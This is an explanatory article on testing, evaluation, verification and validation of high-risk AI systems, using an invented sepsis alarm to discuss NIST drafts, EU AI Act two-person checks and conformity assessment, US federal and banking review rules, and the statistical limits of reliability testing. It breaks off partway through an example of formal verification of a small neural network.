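# Testing, evaluation, verification and validation of high-risk AI systems: independent second checks and their limits

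## What testing, evaluation, verification and validation mean

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) checks whether an AI system does what its builders committed to, and whether that is useful to the people who depend on it. Both questions are older than AI, and engineers also ask them about aircraft, pacemakers and accounting software. Where a wrong answer can harm someone's health, finances or liberty, laws and engineering standards often add a second check to the builder's own. This may be an outside body's examination of the whole system, or a requirement that two people each confirm a single result before anyone acts on it.

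A second check is worth doing only if it catches what the first one missed. That depends partly on what the checker is looking for, so the differences between testing, evaluation, verification and validation matter. An assessor who verifies that a system meets its specification, but doesn't validate that it meets its users' needs, can approve a useless product.

### How the four words relate

The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline of a future standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), clearly explains how testing, evaluation, verification and validation relate. Evaluation is the general activity, which NIST defines as using a documented method to determine, by numbers or by judgement, whether and how far something meets a documented set of criteria. Comparing several software suppliers is evaluation, and so is checking whether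 an AI system conforms to a standard.

Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals. Verification aims to ensure that the output of design and development meets the input requirements. Validation aims to ensure that the resulting product meets the requirements of its intended use. NIST credits its wording of both definitions to ISO 9000, the quality-management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization.

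Testing is one of several methods of evaluation. NIST defines it as determining one or more measurable characteristics by a strictly specified procedure that someone else could repeat. Examples include counting how many inputs from a fixed dataset a system answers correctly, and sending it many queries at once to see how it performs. Other methods include interviewing users and reading the design closely. Verification and validation can each use any mix of these methods, so a supplier who says only that a product was "tested" has not told the buyer what the test was for.

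According to NIST, an evaluator validating a system must know its use, its context and the needs of the organisation that will run it. NIST does not set this condition for verification, so a software company can verify its product against the requirements in its own office but cannot validate it there. NIST notes that a model's developer understands it deeply but seldom learns how resellers and end users will use it, while end users know what they need but lack the developer's technical insight.

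### A sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. Suppose that a hospital orders an alarm that reads each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, computes a risk of sepsis, and calls a nurse when the risk is high. (The alarm and all its figures are invented; real sepsis models come up later, under validation.)

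The hospital and the company agree on a specification, the written statement of what the system must do. The alarm must recompute a patient's risk within ten seconds of each new reading. It must flag at least 80% of patients with sepsis and raise false alarms for no more than 10% of the rest.

Checking whether the alarm was right also requires an oracle, the engineers' term for whatever is used to judge whether an observed output is correct. An oracle can be a labelled answer, a rule, a reference program or a person. As its oracle, the company uses the diagnosis codes that hospital staff enter when a patient goes home.

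It runs the alarm on the records of 10,000 past admissions, 500 of which carry a code for sepsis. The alarm flags 430 of the 500, or 86%, and wrongly flags 855 of the other 9,500, or 9%. Every risk score arrives within ten seconds. The run is a test, and comparing its results with the specification is verification, which the alarm passes.

The hospital then installs the system on two wards and finds that patients do not receive antibiotics any sooner. Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect sepsis, and the model has learned to treat that order as a strong sign of it, so the alarm mostly sounds after a doctor already suspects sepsis. The times in the old records show the same pattern. For 340 of the 430 patients, a doctor had ordered antibiotics before the alarm went off. The alarm could have made a difference for only the other 90, or 18% of the 500 patients, and there were more than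 nine false alarms for each of those 90. The system has passed verification but failed validation. The code does what the specification requires, but the specification doesn't mention timing, so programmers can't find the fault by checking the code against it.

A system can also fail verification and still work well in use. A rival company's sepsis alarm takes four minutes to recompute a risk, so it fails verification against a ten-second limit. Yet nurses reach patients with sepsis two hours earlier than they used to, and they keep answering the alarm month after month. Someone had copied the ten-second limit from the specification for a heart monitor. Sepsis develops over hours, and a four-minute delay does no harm on these wards.

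The hospital would still be wrong to excuse the failure. Four minutes might matter in another department, and a company that may ignore one requirement because the product works has a reason to ignore others. It would be better to change the requirement openly, record the reason, and verify the alarm against the new requirement.

### The same words in other trades

When building a model, machine-learning engineers fit it to one part of their data and hold back another part, the "validation set", to compare versions of the model and choose its settings. The held-back records usually come from the same source as the training records and carry the same labels, and an engineer can use them without knowing anything about wards or nurses. A hospital alarm that sounds too late could therefore still score very well on its validation set. The term "test data" is less confusing. NIST observes that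 in AI it often means only inputs from outside the training data, and sees no problem with this as long as readers can tell which sense is meant.

"Biometric verification" means comparing a person's face or fingerprint with the one on file for the identity they claim, as an automated passport gate does. Searching a whole database for a match is biometric identification. Engineers use "verification" in a different sense, so verifying a biometric verification system means checking the system against its specification.

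Formal verification is the strictest method of verification. It proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, including those nobody has tested. NIST judges that this is not generally achievable for large models.

Standards bodies disagree about how these terms relate. A draft technical specification from ISO/IEC, the partnership of two international standards organisations, covers the verification and validation of AI systems and lists "formal methods, simulation and evaluation" as approaches to them. It therefore treats evaluation as one way of verifying and validating a system, while NIST treats verification and validation as two ways of evaluating one. The disagreement does little harm in itself, but buyers should check how an assessment report defines these terms before relying on its conclusion.

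### Why learned systems are harder to check

A programmer writes the rule for an ordinary alarm, so a checker can read the rule and object to it. The sepsis alarm's rule came from a training program that fitted it to old records, and it is spread across a large set of numbers that no one can read as a sentence about patients. Checkers cannot always go back to the records either, because a training dataset may be partly unavailable or too big to review, as NIST points out. They have to infer the rule from its behaviour, so they can miss, for example, that the alarm waits for the blood culture.

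Testing an AI system's behaviour also gives the checker probabilities rather than certainties. The alarm caught 430 of 500 patients with sepsis, or 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 89%, which is above the required 80%. If the company had tested it on only 50 such patients and it had caught 43, the score would still have been 86%, but the interval would have been about 74% to 93%, too wide to show that the alarm met its specification. NIST warns that people who receive evaluation results will have to accept that many findings are probabilistic, and that the findings apply to new cases only if the sample allows it.

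Engineers normally test a complicated product by checking each unit, then checking that the units fit together. NIST lists several reasons why this often works badly for AI. A model can behave unpredictably, which makes it hard to reason about its effect on the components that depend on it, and many systems consist of parts that influence one another in several directions at once. Those parts include people. When the sepsis alarm gives a patient a high score, a nurse will probably measure that patient more often, and the new measurements feed into the next score. Examining only the model or only the nurse would not reveal this loop. The same model may also need different checks on different wards, because the way to evaluate a component can change with the context in which the system operates, according to NIST's web page *SI measurement and evaluation*.

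Test results can become outdated when a system's surroundings change. If the hospital buys a new blood analyser, or opens a cancer ward full of patients whose ordinary readings look alarming, last year's 86% was measured under conditions that no longer apply. Some systems also change by themselves because they keep learning in use. NIST treats evaluation results in general, and AI results especially, as tied to the time of the evaluation, so it expects some systems to need repeated or continuous evaluation.

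Another difficulty is turning an aim into something measurable, which must happen before any check can begin. "Useful to nurses" might become the number of seconds before a nurse responds, which anyone can measure reliably but which leaves out most of what the hospital cares about. A survey would cover more but measure it less exactly. NIST presents this as a trade-off and adds that TEVV may never fully settle some aims, including several contested ones about ethical behaviour.

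*AI Red Teaming*, a post from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treats AI TEVV as part of the TEVV that engineers have used on software for more than four decades, rather than as a separate discipline, and urges people who evaluate AI not to start from scratch. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) CISA and NIST differ more in tone than in substance. CISA is discussing strategy and operations, and grants that the tools differ, while NIST is discussing how much certainty the results can support. For example, a hospital could use the same approval process for its sepsis alarm as for its payroll software and still have to interpret the alarm's test results more cautiously.

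### Where the NIST drafts stand

None of NIST's definitions is yet part of a finished standard. NIST released the outline on 29 July 2025, according to *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing*, a client notice from the law firm Akin Gump (2025). NIST took comments until September 2025 and plans to turn the outline into a "zero draft", a full proposal that it will submit to the American committee that contributes to ISO/IEC's work on AI. After that, NIST will have no more say over the text than any other contributor. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards, reported in the 2026 slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that staff were working on concrete text. The project's web page, updated on 14 August 2026, lists only the outline for TEVV, although the other draft, on documentation, had come out in July.

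Meanwhile the agency has published something more practical. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the first public draft of NIST AI 200-2 on 7 August, with comments open until 6 October. An organisation that follows the framework builds its own assessment, a "TEVV-Athlon", in which Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, the units that relate to whatever it wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages:

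1. Articulate and organize.
2. Define and construct.
3. Apply and measure.
4. Synthesize and interrogate.

For the sepsis alarm, the hospital would first write down its aim, which is for patients to receive treatment sooner. It would then choose measurements relevant to that aim, such as the time from alarm to antibiotics, take them on the wards, and assess which conclusions they do and do not support. If the hospital had worked in this order from the start, it would probably have noticed the missing timing requirement before anyone wrote the specification.

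Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, likes that the draft has no standard list of tests, and highlights its warning about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people target it. Marks gives little attention to a drawback of this freedom. If every organisation designs its own assessment, outsiders will find it harder to compare two of them, or to notice that an organisation has chosen the questions its system answers well. NIST also asked for comments on the draft's definitions of the four words, so they may still change. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that a draft from earlier in the year, NIST AI 800-2, covers only one kind of evaluation, the automated benchmark.

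An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed NIST to adopt the term "super intelligence", according to NIST's *Super intelligence* page, and the agency now writes "SI" in many places where it used to write "AI". The term does not imply any particular level of ability, and NIST now dates its "SI" evaluations back to the automated fingerprint systems of the late 1960s. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment. It is to succeed the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, which called for a TEVV methodology. The TEVV-Athlon draft responds to that call.

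### Two kinds of second check

Every check involves a builder and a checker, each of which can be a person, a team or a model. The builder makes the system or produces the first result, and the checker examines what the builder made. A second check can apply to the system or to one of its results.

In an independent check of an AI system, a person or body outside the team that built it examines the whole product, usually before it goes into use and perhaps again later. Kim, Kuehnert and Lai (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe a framework for such assessments that covers both how an organisation built its system and what the system does. They tried it on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and a housing allocation tool in a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. They report early evidence that the framework is usable in both settings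 and finds problems specific to each system, though two systems and six interviews are too few to establish much more.

A two-person check applies to a single result. For example, it could require a nurse and a doctor to each confirm that a patient probably has sepsis before anyone acts on the alarm. The law requires both kinds of check in certain cases, described in the next section.

The assessor's review and the two-person check are poor substitutes for each other. An assessor with 10,000 records can see that the alarm usually comes too late, which the nurse and doctor at the bedside cannot learn from a single alarm. But they can see that a patient is flushed and breathless from climbing the stairs, which an assessor will not know. Because the nurse and doctor meet only when the alarm sounds, they can stop a false alarm but never review the patients for whom it stayed silent, of whom there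 were 70 in the company's test.

Both kinds of check can fail because of a shared blind spot, a kind of error that the builder tends to make and the checker tends to miss. Suppose some patients had sepsis that nobody recorded. The company trained its alarm on the discharge codes, so the alarm learned not to sound for patients like these. If the assessor uses the same codes as an oracle, each missed case counts as a correct answer, and the assessor's report will be favourable however honest and careful the assessor is.

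A nurse and a doctor at the bedside can share a blind spot that comes from training and habit. Older people can have sepsis without a fever. If both clinicians learned to look for fever first, the nurse may dismiss a true alarm for an elderly patient with a normal temperature, and the doctor may well agree. The hospital will then record that two qualified people examined the case separately and reached the same conclusion.

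## When a second check is required, and why

The clearest legal example of a two-person check is Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It covers systems that pick people out of a crowd or an archive by their faces, voices or other bodily features. An organisation that uses one may not act on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The Act also requires every high-risk system to be assessed as a whole, and an outside body must assess some of them. US rules rely more on reviewers inside the organisation.

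### The two-person rule

The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines a remote biometric identification system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The Commission's *Biometrics* page includes two stadium examples. If ceiling cameras film an incident and someone later searches a database for the offenders, the system counts as remote identification because the people in the crowd did nothing to take part. A camera at the gate that looks for blacklisted visitors does not count, because each visitor has to step in front of it. The distinction depends on participation and has little to do with how much harm a mistake would do, since a visitor whom the gate camera confuses with a banned one still misses the game.

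Searching a database also produces more mistakes than checking one person against one record, because it makes more comparisons. A phone that checks its owner's face makes only one. Suppose that the stadium has clear images of 40 people near a fight and a database of 50,000 supporters. (These figures are invented.) The search makes 2 million comparisons. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, the club should expect about two false matches from this search.

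The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, gives duties to two organisations. The provider, which develops the system, must build in or prescribe measures to ensure double confirmation. The deployer, which uses the system, must not act or make decisions based on an identification that lacks this confirmation. Both people who confirm the match need "the necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 does not specify training hours or a pass mark, so providers and deployers have to work out what is necessary. For matching faces, competence presumably includes being able to tell two similar strangers apart. Authority presumably includes being free to reject a match that a superior wants to accept, without losing shifts or being penalised in some other way.

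The Act does not define "separately". The explanatory paragraph behind the rule, on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73* page, makes the requirement fairly easy to meet. The two people may belong to the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log each verification automatically. The legislators also wanted to avoid unnecessary burden and delay. Neither text requires a blind check, in which the second person does not see the first person's judgement. An operator could confirm a match, turn the screen towards a colleague and ask for another click, and the log would show two confirmations. It is unclear whether a court would consider them separate.

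The wording also doesn't settle what happens when people disagree. If two people confirm a match and a third rejects it, a literal reader could argue that "at least two" have confirmed it and that the club may go ahead. The rule applies only when a deployer acts on an identification, so no second check is required if the system fails to recognise someone it was meant to find. This fits the recital's stated concern, which is the consequences of an incorrect match for the person matched.

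The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. That judgement has to be made in law, so a police force cannot make it for itself. The exception could still remove much of what the rule covers. At least three of the Commission's seven examples of remote identification are criminal investigations, including a search for a terrorist living undercover. A country that used the exception fully would hold football clubs and broadcasters to a stricter rule than the police, who can arrest people. The only justification in the recital is the "specificities" of these fields. A separate ban in Article 5 does limit the police, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that it applies only to identification that is remote, in real time, in a publicly accessible space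 and for law enforcement. The ban therefore does not cover a search of yesterday's footage.

The two-person rule does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force a few days earlier postponed it (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

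The rules are more lenient for older systems. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives the provider a reason not to make major improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private stadium could keep using an old system indefinitely.

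### Who assesses the whole system

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The type of system determines whether the provider may do this itself. The rules below combine the European Commission's *Article 43* text with the Omnibus amendments.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics: remote identification, sensitive categorisation, emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses to assess the system itself |
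| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit, policing and the courts | The provider |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A provider of biometric systems must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated for this work, if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and common specifications are the Commission's substitute for them. When police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, the public authority that supervises the market acts as the notified body.

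*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out how a provider assesses its own system. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, then examines its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems. The procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* differs mainly in that a notified body examines both, and it also keeps the quality management system under surveillance afterwards.

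A company can approve its own software for ranking job applicants or assessing credit. The European Commission's *Recital 125* gives a partly practical reason for this. Professional certifiers know product safety, but the risks here are different, so the legislators limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". They did not argue that a bad hiring system does less harm than a bad emotion detector. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to the uses that companies now assess themselves, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

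The Omnibus rewrote the rule for products. The sepsis alarm from the previous section would probably be a medical device, so its maker would follow the medical-device procedure, which would include assessment of the AI Act's requirements and the maker's quality management system. Including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. If a product law allows assessment without one, the manufacturer may use that option only after applying standards or specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A product that also falls under Annex III follows the product procedure. Machinery is no longer in this group, and the Commission must write the corresponding AI requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

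A substantial modification triggers a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) also notes that Article 46 allows exemptions from the procedure in exceptional cases. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the EU's AI Office is usually responsible for any outside assessment. The Commission then assigns the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly.

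Article 43 still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems and Article 43 is in the fifth. This makes little difference in practice, because the requirements that an assessor would check do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

### Review inside American institutions

The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, sets the current rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. The rules concern "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as rights, safety or access to public services. A system stays in this category even if a person oversees the decision. Presumed high-impact uses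 include medical diagnosis and risk assessment, as well as biometric identification by law enforcement. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they had put the minimum practices in place, and they must stop using high-impact systems that do not comply. The practices do not bind the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum excludes national security systems altogether.

A federal veterans' hospital that wanted the sepsis alarm would have to test it before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the company withheld the code and the model, the hospital could send the alarm test cases and observe the results. It would also have to write an impact assessment comparing the alarm's expected benefit with the way staff already work. In doing so, it might well find that the alarm usually sounds too late to help. In this respect, the American rule is closer to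 validation than Article 43, under which an assessor compares the system with a list of legal requirements.

Someone in the agency who took no part in the development must then review the impact assessment and identify concerns or gaps. The agency must file the reviewer's comments with the assessment and show them to the official who signs to accept the risk, but the reviewer has no veto. The memorandum's seven minimum practices do not include a two-person check of individual results, even for face matching.

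An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system, after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and normally publish a summary. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. These rules constrain the officer, but under the memorandum the officer is also expected to "champion" the agency's AI goals, so the person who decides on waivers has a duty to promote the technology.

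Banks have a longer tradition of internal checking. For 15 years their main reference was SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. It is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the other two announced in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) and the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks, and the FDIC insures deposits.)

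The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which experts critically analyse a model from development through to use and get it changed where necessary. They need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the bank to bring about a change. This last condition is more demanding than anything in M-25-21, whose reviewer needs only to comment. The regulators divide validation into assessing whether the model's design is sound and comparing its outputs with what happened, and they want banks to monitor models after that. Validation normally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, but should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider limiting its use.

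The guidance is advisory, so supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The Federal Reserve describes it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so a bank can have an established procedure for challenging a conventional credit-scoring model but no equivalent guidance for an AI agent that handles loan applications. The regulators plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's note.

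### Reasons for a second check

A builder who misunderstands the problem will usually write the same misunderstanding into the tests, as the sepsis company did with its discharge codes. A second person can help if they start from a different source of information, such as the ward. An assessor who starts from the provider's documentation has to notice what is missing from it.

The two people at the stadium have a similar difficulty. The software has searched 50,000 faces for the ones most like the offender's, so when it is wrong, it has usually picked someone who resembles the offender. Both people then see the same resemblance in the same two photographs. They would do better with evidence the software never used, such as whether the supporter had a ticket that day.

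Builders also gain from a pass. They lose if the product later fails, and a company with a reputation to protect may test itself hard, but the loss comes later and much of it falls on patients or supporters. The bank regulators have this problem in mind when they warn of misaligned incentives between the groups that develop and validate models. Moving the check to someone else solves it only if that person does not share the gain. A federal reviewer works for the agency that wants the system, and a provider going to a notified body may choose any one it likes. (Engineering standards grade degrees of independence, and some laws require outside audits of frontier models; both belong to the later section on choosing an assessor.)

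It makes sense to check first when nobody can repair the damage afterwards. A night wrongly spent in a cell can't be given back the way a bank fee can be refunded. Yet waiting can do irreversible harm too. M-25-21 gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that has to act at once, so waiting for a person's approval would not be practicable. Similarly, if a nurse has to find a doctor before responding to a sepsis alarm, the delay may do more harm than responding to false alarms would. The hospital would do better to let one nurse start the tests, and to require two signatures before sending home a patient for whom the alarm has sounded.

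The strongest argument for a second check on remote identification seems to be that its victims cannot object in time. They took no active part, so they may not know that a search happened until a letter or a police officer arrives. Someone refused a bank loan knows about the refusal and can send in more payslips. M-25-21 requires agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, which can partly serve as a second check. But an appeal comes after the decision, and a person in custody will find it hard to make one.

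This argument also counts against the exception for police and border authorities, whose mistakes are among the hardest to contest. Defenders of the exception can reply that a police match usually begins an inquiry, before prosecutors and courts are involved, and that a small border post may not have a second trained person on duty at night. This reply has some force for a burglary investigation but much less at a border, where a guard may turn a traveller away minutes after the match.

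### The case against

A second check takes more staff time, though not always twice as much. Suppose a control room receives 200 matches a day and each person needs three minutes to examine one. One person checking every match needs 10 hours, and two people checking every match need 20 hours between them. But a single rejection is enough to stop a match, so the second person needs to see only those that the first accepted. If the first person accepts 50, the total falls to 12.5 hours. However, the second person then knows that a colleague has accepted every match they see, so the check is no longer blind.

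Outside assessment takes time to set up as well as to perform. When EU legislators postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III by 16 months, they blamed late standards and member states' slowness in setting up authorities and assessment arrangements. In the meantime, people assessed by these systems are protected by neither the outside check nor the requirements it was meant to enforce. A more modest requirement might have started on time. Delay matters far less when checking an individual identification at the stadium, since nobody needs to ban a supporter within the hour.

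A second check can also dilute responsibility. Each person may check less carefully because the other is also checking. The section on two-person checks covers experiments on pairs of checkers. M-25-21 partly addresses this problem by having one named person sign to accept the risk. Article 14 does not require anyone to sign for the joint decision, so after a wrongful ban each checker can blame the other.

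The last objection is that a second check can give false reassurance. The Federal Reserve warns that a material risk can remain in a model even after rigorous validation. People who hear that the model passed may stop looking for that risk. Regulators face a similar problem when they try to find out whether human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take a lot of resources because the settings differ so much. The two-person rule suits a checklist because an inspector can count the confirmations in the log. But if both people at the stadium confirmed every match last year, the log would show perfect compliance even if neither of them had ever compared the faces.

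## Verifying and testing a system against its specification

To find out whether a system meets its specification, someone has to compare its outputs with answers they trust, on enough cases for the comparison to mean something. The sepsis alarm can show how this works. Suppose that the company has retrained it without the blood-culture order, and that the hospital has added a requirement: the alarm must work for patients of all ages. (The figures for the alarm are invented, as before.)

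### From a requirement to a result

Nobody can test the requirement "must work for patients of all ages" until the hospital defines "work." The hospital chooses three age groups and sets a limit of 20% missed sepsis cases in each. A case counts as missed unless the alarm sounds before a doctor orders antibiotics, a condition the old specification omitted. The hospital keeps the limit on false alarms because an alarm that sounded constantly would miss no cases.

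The hospital also needs a better oracle than discharge codes, which leave out every patient whose sepsis nobody recorded. It asks a panel of doctors to read the full records after the patients have gone home, without seeing whether the alarm sounded. The panel reads a random sample of all admissions, because reading only the records with a sepsis code would miss the uncoded cases. If one admission in 20 involves sepsis, the panel must read 8,000 records to find 400 cases, which takes more than 1,300 hours at ten minutes a record. It could save time by reading all the coded records and only some of the others, but the arithmetic would be harder and the result less precise.

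The sample must come from patients whose records the company never used to build the alarm. The hospital samples each age group separately because sepsis is less common in younger adults, and a single random sample might contain only a few dozen younger adults with sepsis.

The hospital then sets the pass mark, before anyone runs the alarm. An alarm that truly misses 20% of cases will sometimes do better on a lucky sample, and the hospital wants it to pass this way no more than 5% of the time. With 200 sepsis cases in a group, this means allowing at most 30 misses, or 15%. But a good alarm can also fail. One with a true miss rate of 14% would pass in a given group only about 70% of the time, and in all three groups only about a third of the time. With 400 cases per group, the pass mark rises to 66 misses, or 16.5%, and the same alarm would pass in all three groups about 81% of the time. A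 company with a good alarm therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test.

The hospital chooses 400 cases per group and gets these results:

| Age group | Sepsis cases | Missed | Miss rate (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | 400 | 44 | 11% (8–14%) | Pass |
| 50–74 | 400 | 52 | 13% (10–17%) | Pass |
| 75 and over | 400 | 78 | 19.5% (16–24%) | Fail |

The hospital asked for good evidence that the miss rate is below 20%. The observed rate of 19.5% is not enough, because a true rate of 22% could easily have produced 78 misses. If the company and the hospital had not agreed on a limit of 66 misses beforehand, they would now be arguing about the limit already knowing the result. The pooled figure is 174 misses in 1,200 cases, or 14.5%, so the alarm would have passed a test that set only an overall limit.

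The alarm has to pass in every group, so testing more groups makes a good alarm more likely to fail somewhere by chance, but does not make it easier for a bad alarm to pass. The hospital should therefore choose groups for which it has a medical reason to expect a difference. Its report should give the counts and intervals for each group, the version of the alarm, the dates of the records and any cases the panel left out.

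### What a test without failures can show

A limit of 20% is lenient. For a system whose failures kill people, the specification may allow only one failure in 10,000 uses, or far fewer, and testing against it requires a correspondingly larger sample.

Suppose that a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *n* gives

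*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

which is very close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. Conversely, after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean trials. A tester who plans to tolerate one failure needs about 47,000. And 30,000 clean trials on a mixed population support no such claim about patients over 75, who need 30,000 trials of their own.

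The trials also have to be independent. If the alarm reads each of 300 patients 100 times, it produces 30,000 outputs, but readings from the same patient are so alike that the evidence is closer to 300 trials than to 30,000.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate itself to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for that fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to test for them.

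On the same assumptions, a larger fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days. But the company would have to put all those cars on public roads before it knew whether they were safe enough to be there. The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), defends the conclusion on that condition. A company that updates its software every few weeks cannot simply add up the miles from all the versions.

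Aircraft software has to meet much stricter limits. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions. Software failures look random even though software does not wear out, because the inputs that trigger its faults arrive unpredictably. A program that just met the requirement would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers running one copy would expect to wait over a million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait about 114 years.

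Such requirements are not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even one catastrophic failure per billion hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft contains many critical systems. They also conclude that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* hours without failing, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion more failure-free hours must first see it run for a billion.

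Engineers have tried to get around this problem by counting the faults they find and fix, then extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program that, after six repairs, still failed on about 8 inputs in 10,000. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause failures most often are found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one command-and-control system, 12 times as much testing made the expected time to the next failure only 3.6 times as long.

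In some fields, testers can replay old cases faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system takes one input a month and a tester can try ten a second, testing against even their one-in-a-billion requirement takes only 16 days. This partly works for the sepsis alarm, since a computer can replay a year of admissions overnight. But replay does not add sepsis cases or identify which patients had sepsis. If one admission in 20 is a sepsis case, finding 30,000 cases would take 600,000 admissions, and the panel would have to read them all.

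The other option is to use different evidence, such as the builder's record. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini also give, if a company's method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success on the next one at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is a good record for a builder but does not show that the chance of failure is as low as one in a billion. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

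### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification doesn't depend on sampling, so a failure's rarity doesn't matter as long as the proof covers the inputs that cause it.

For a network that classifies images, the property usually verified is local robustness. The verifier takes one image that the network classifies correctly, lets every pixel value change by up to a small amount, and tries to prove that no combination of changes alters the classification. There are too many combinations to test one by one. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, and if each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are more than 10^1,400 possible versions.

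Verifiers instead calculate bounds on what each layer of the network can produce. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example that needs only one addition to become a complete proof. The network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. The second layer adds those two results, then adds 3. The property to prove is that the output is always positive.

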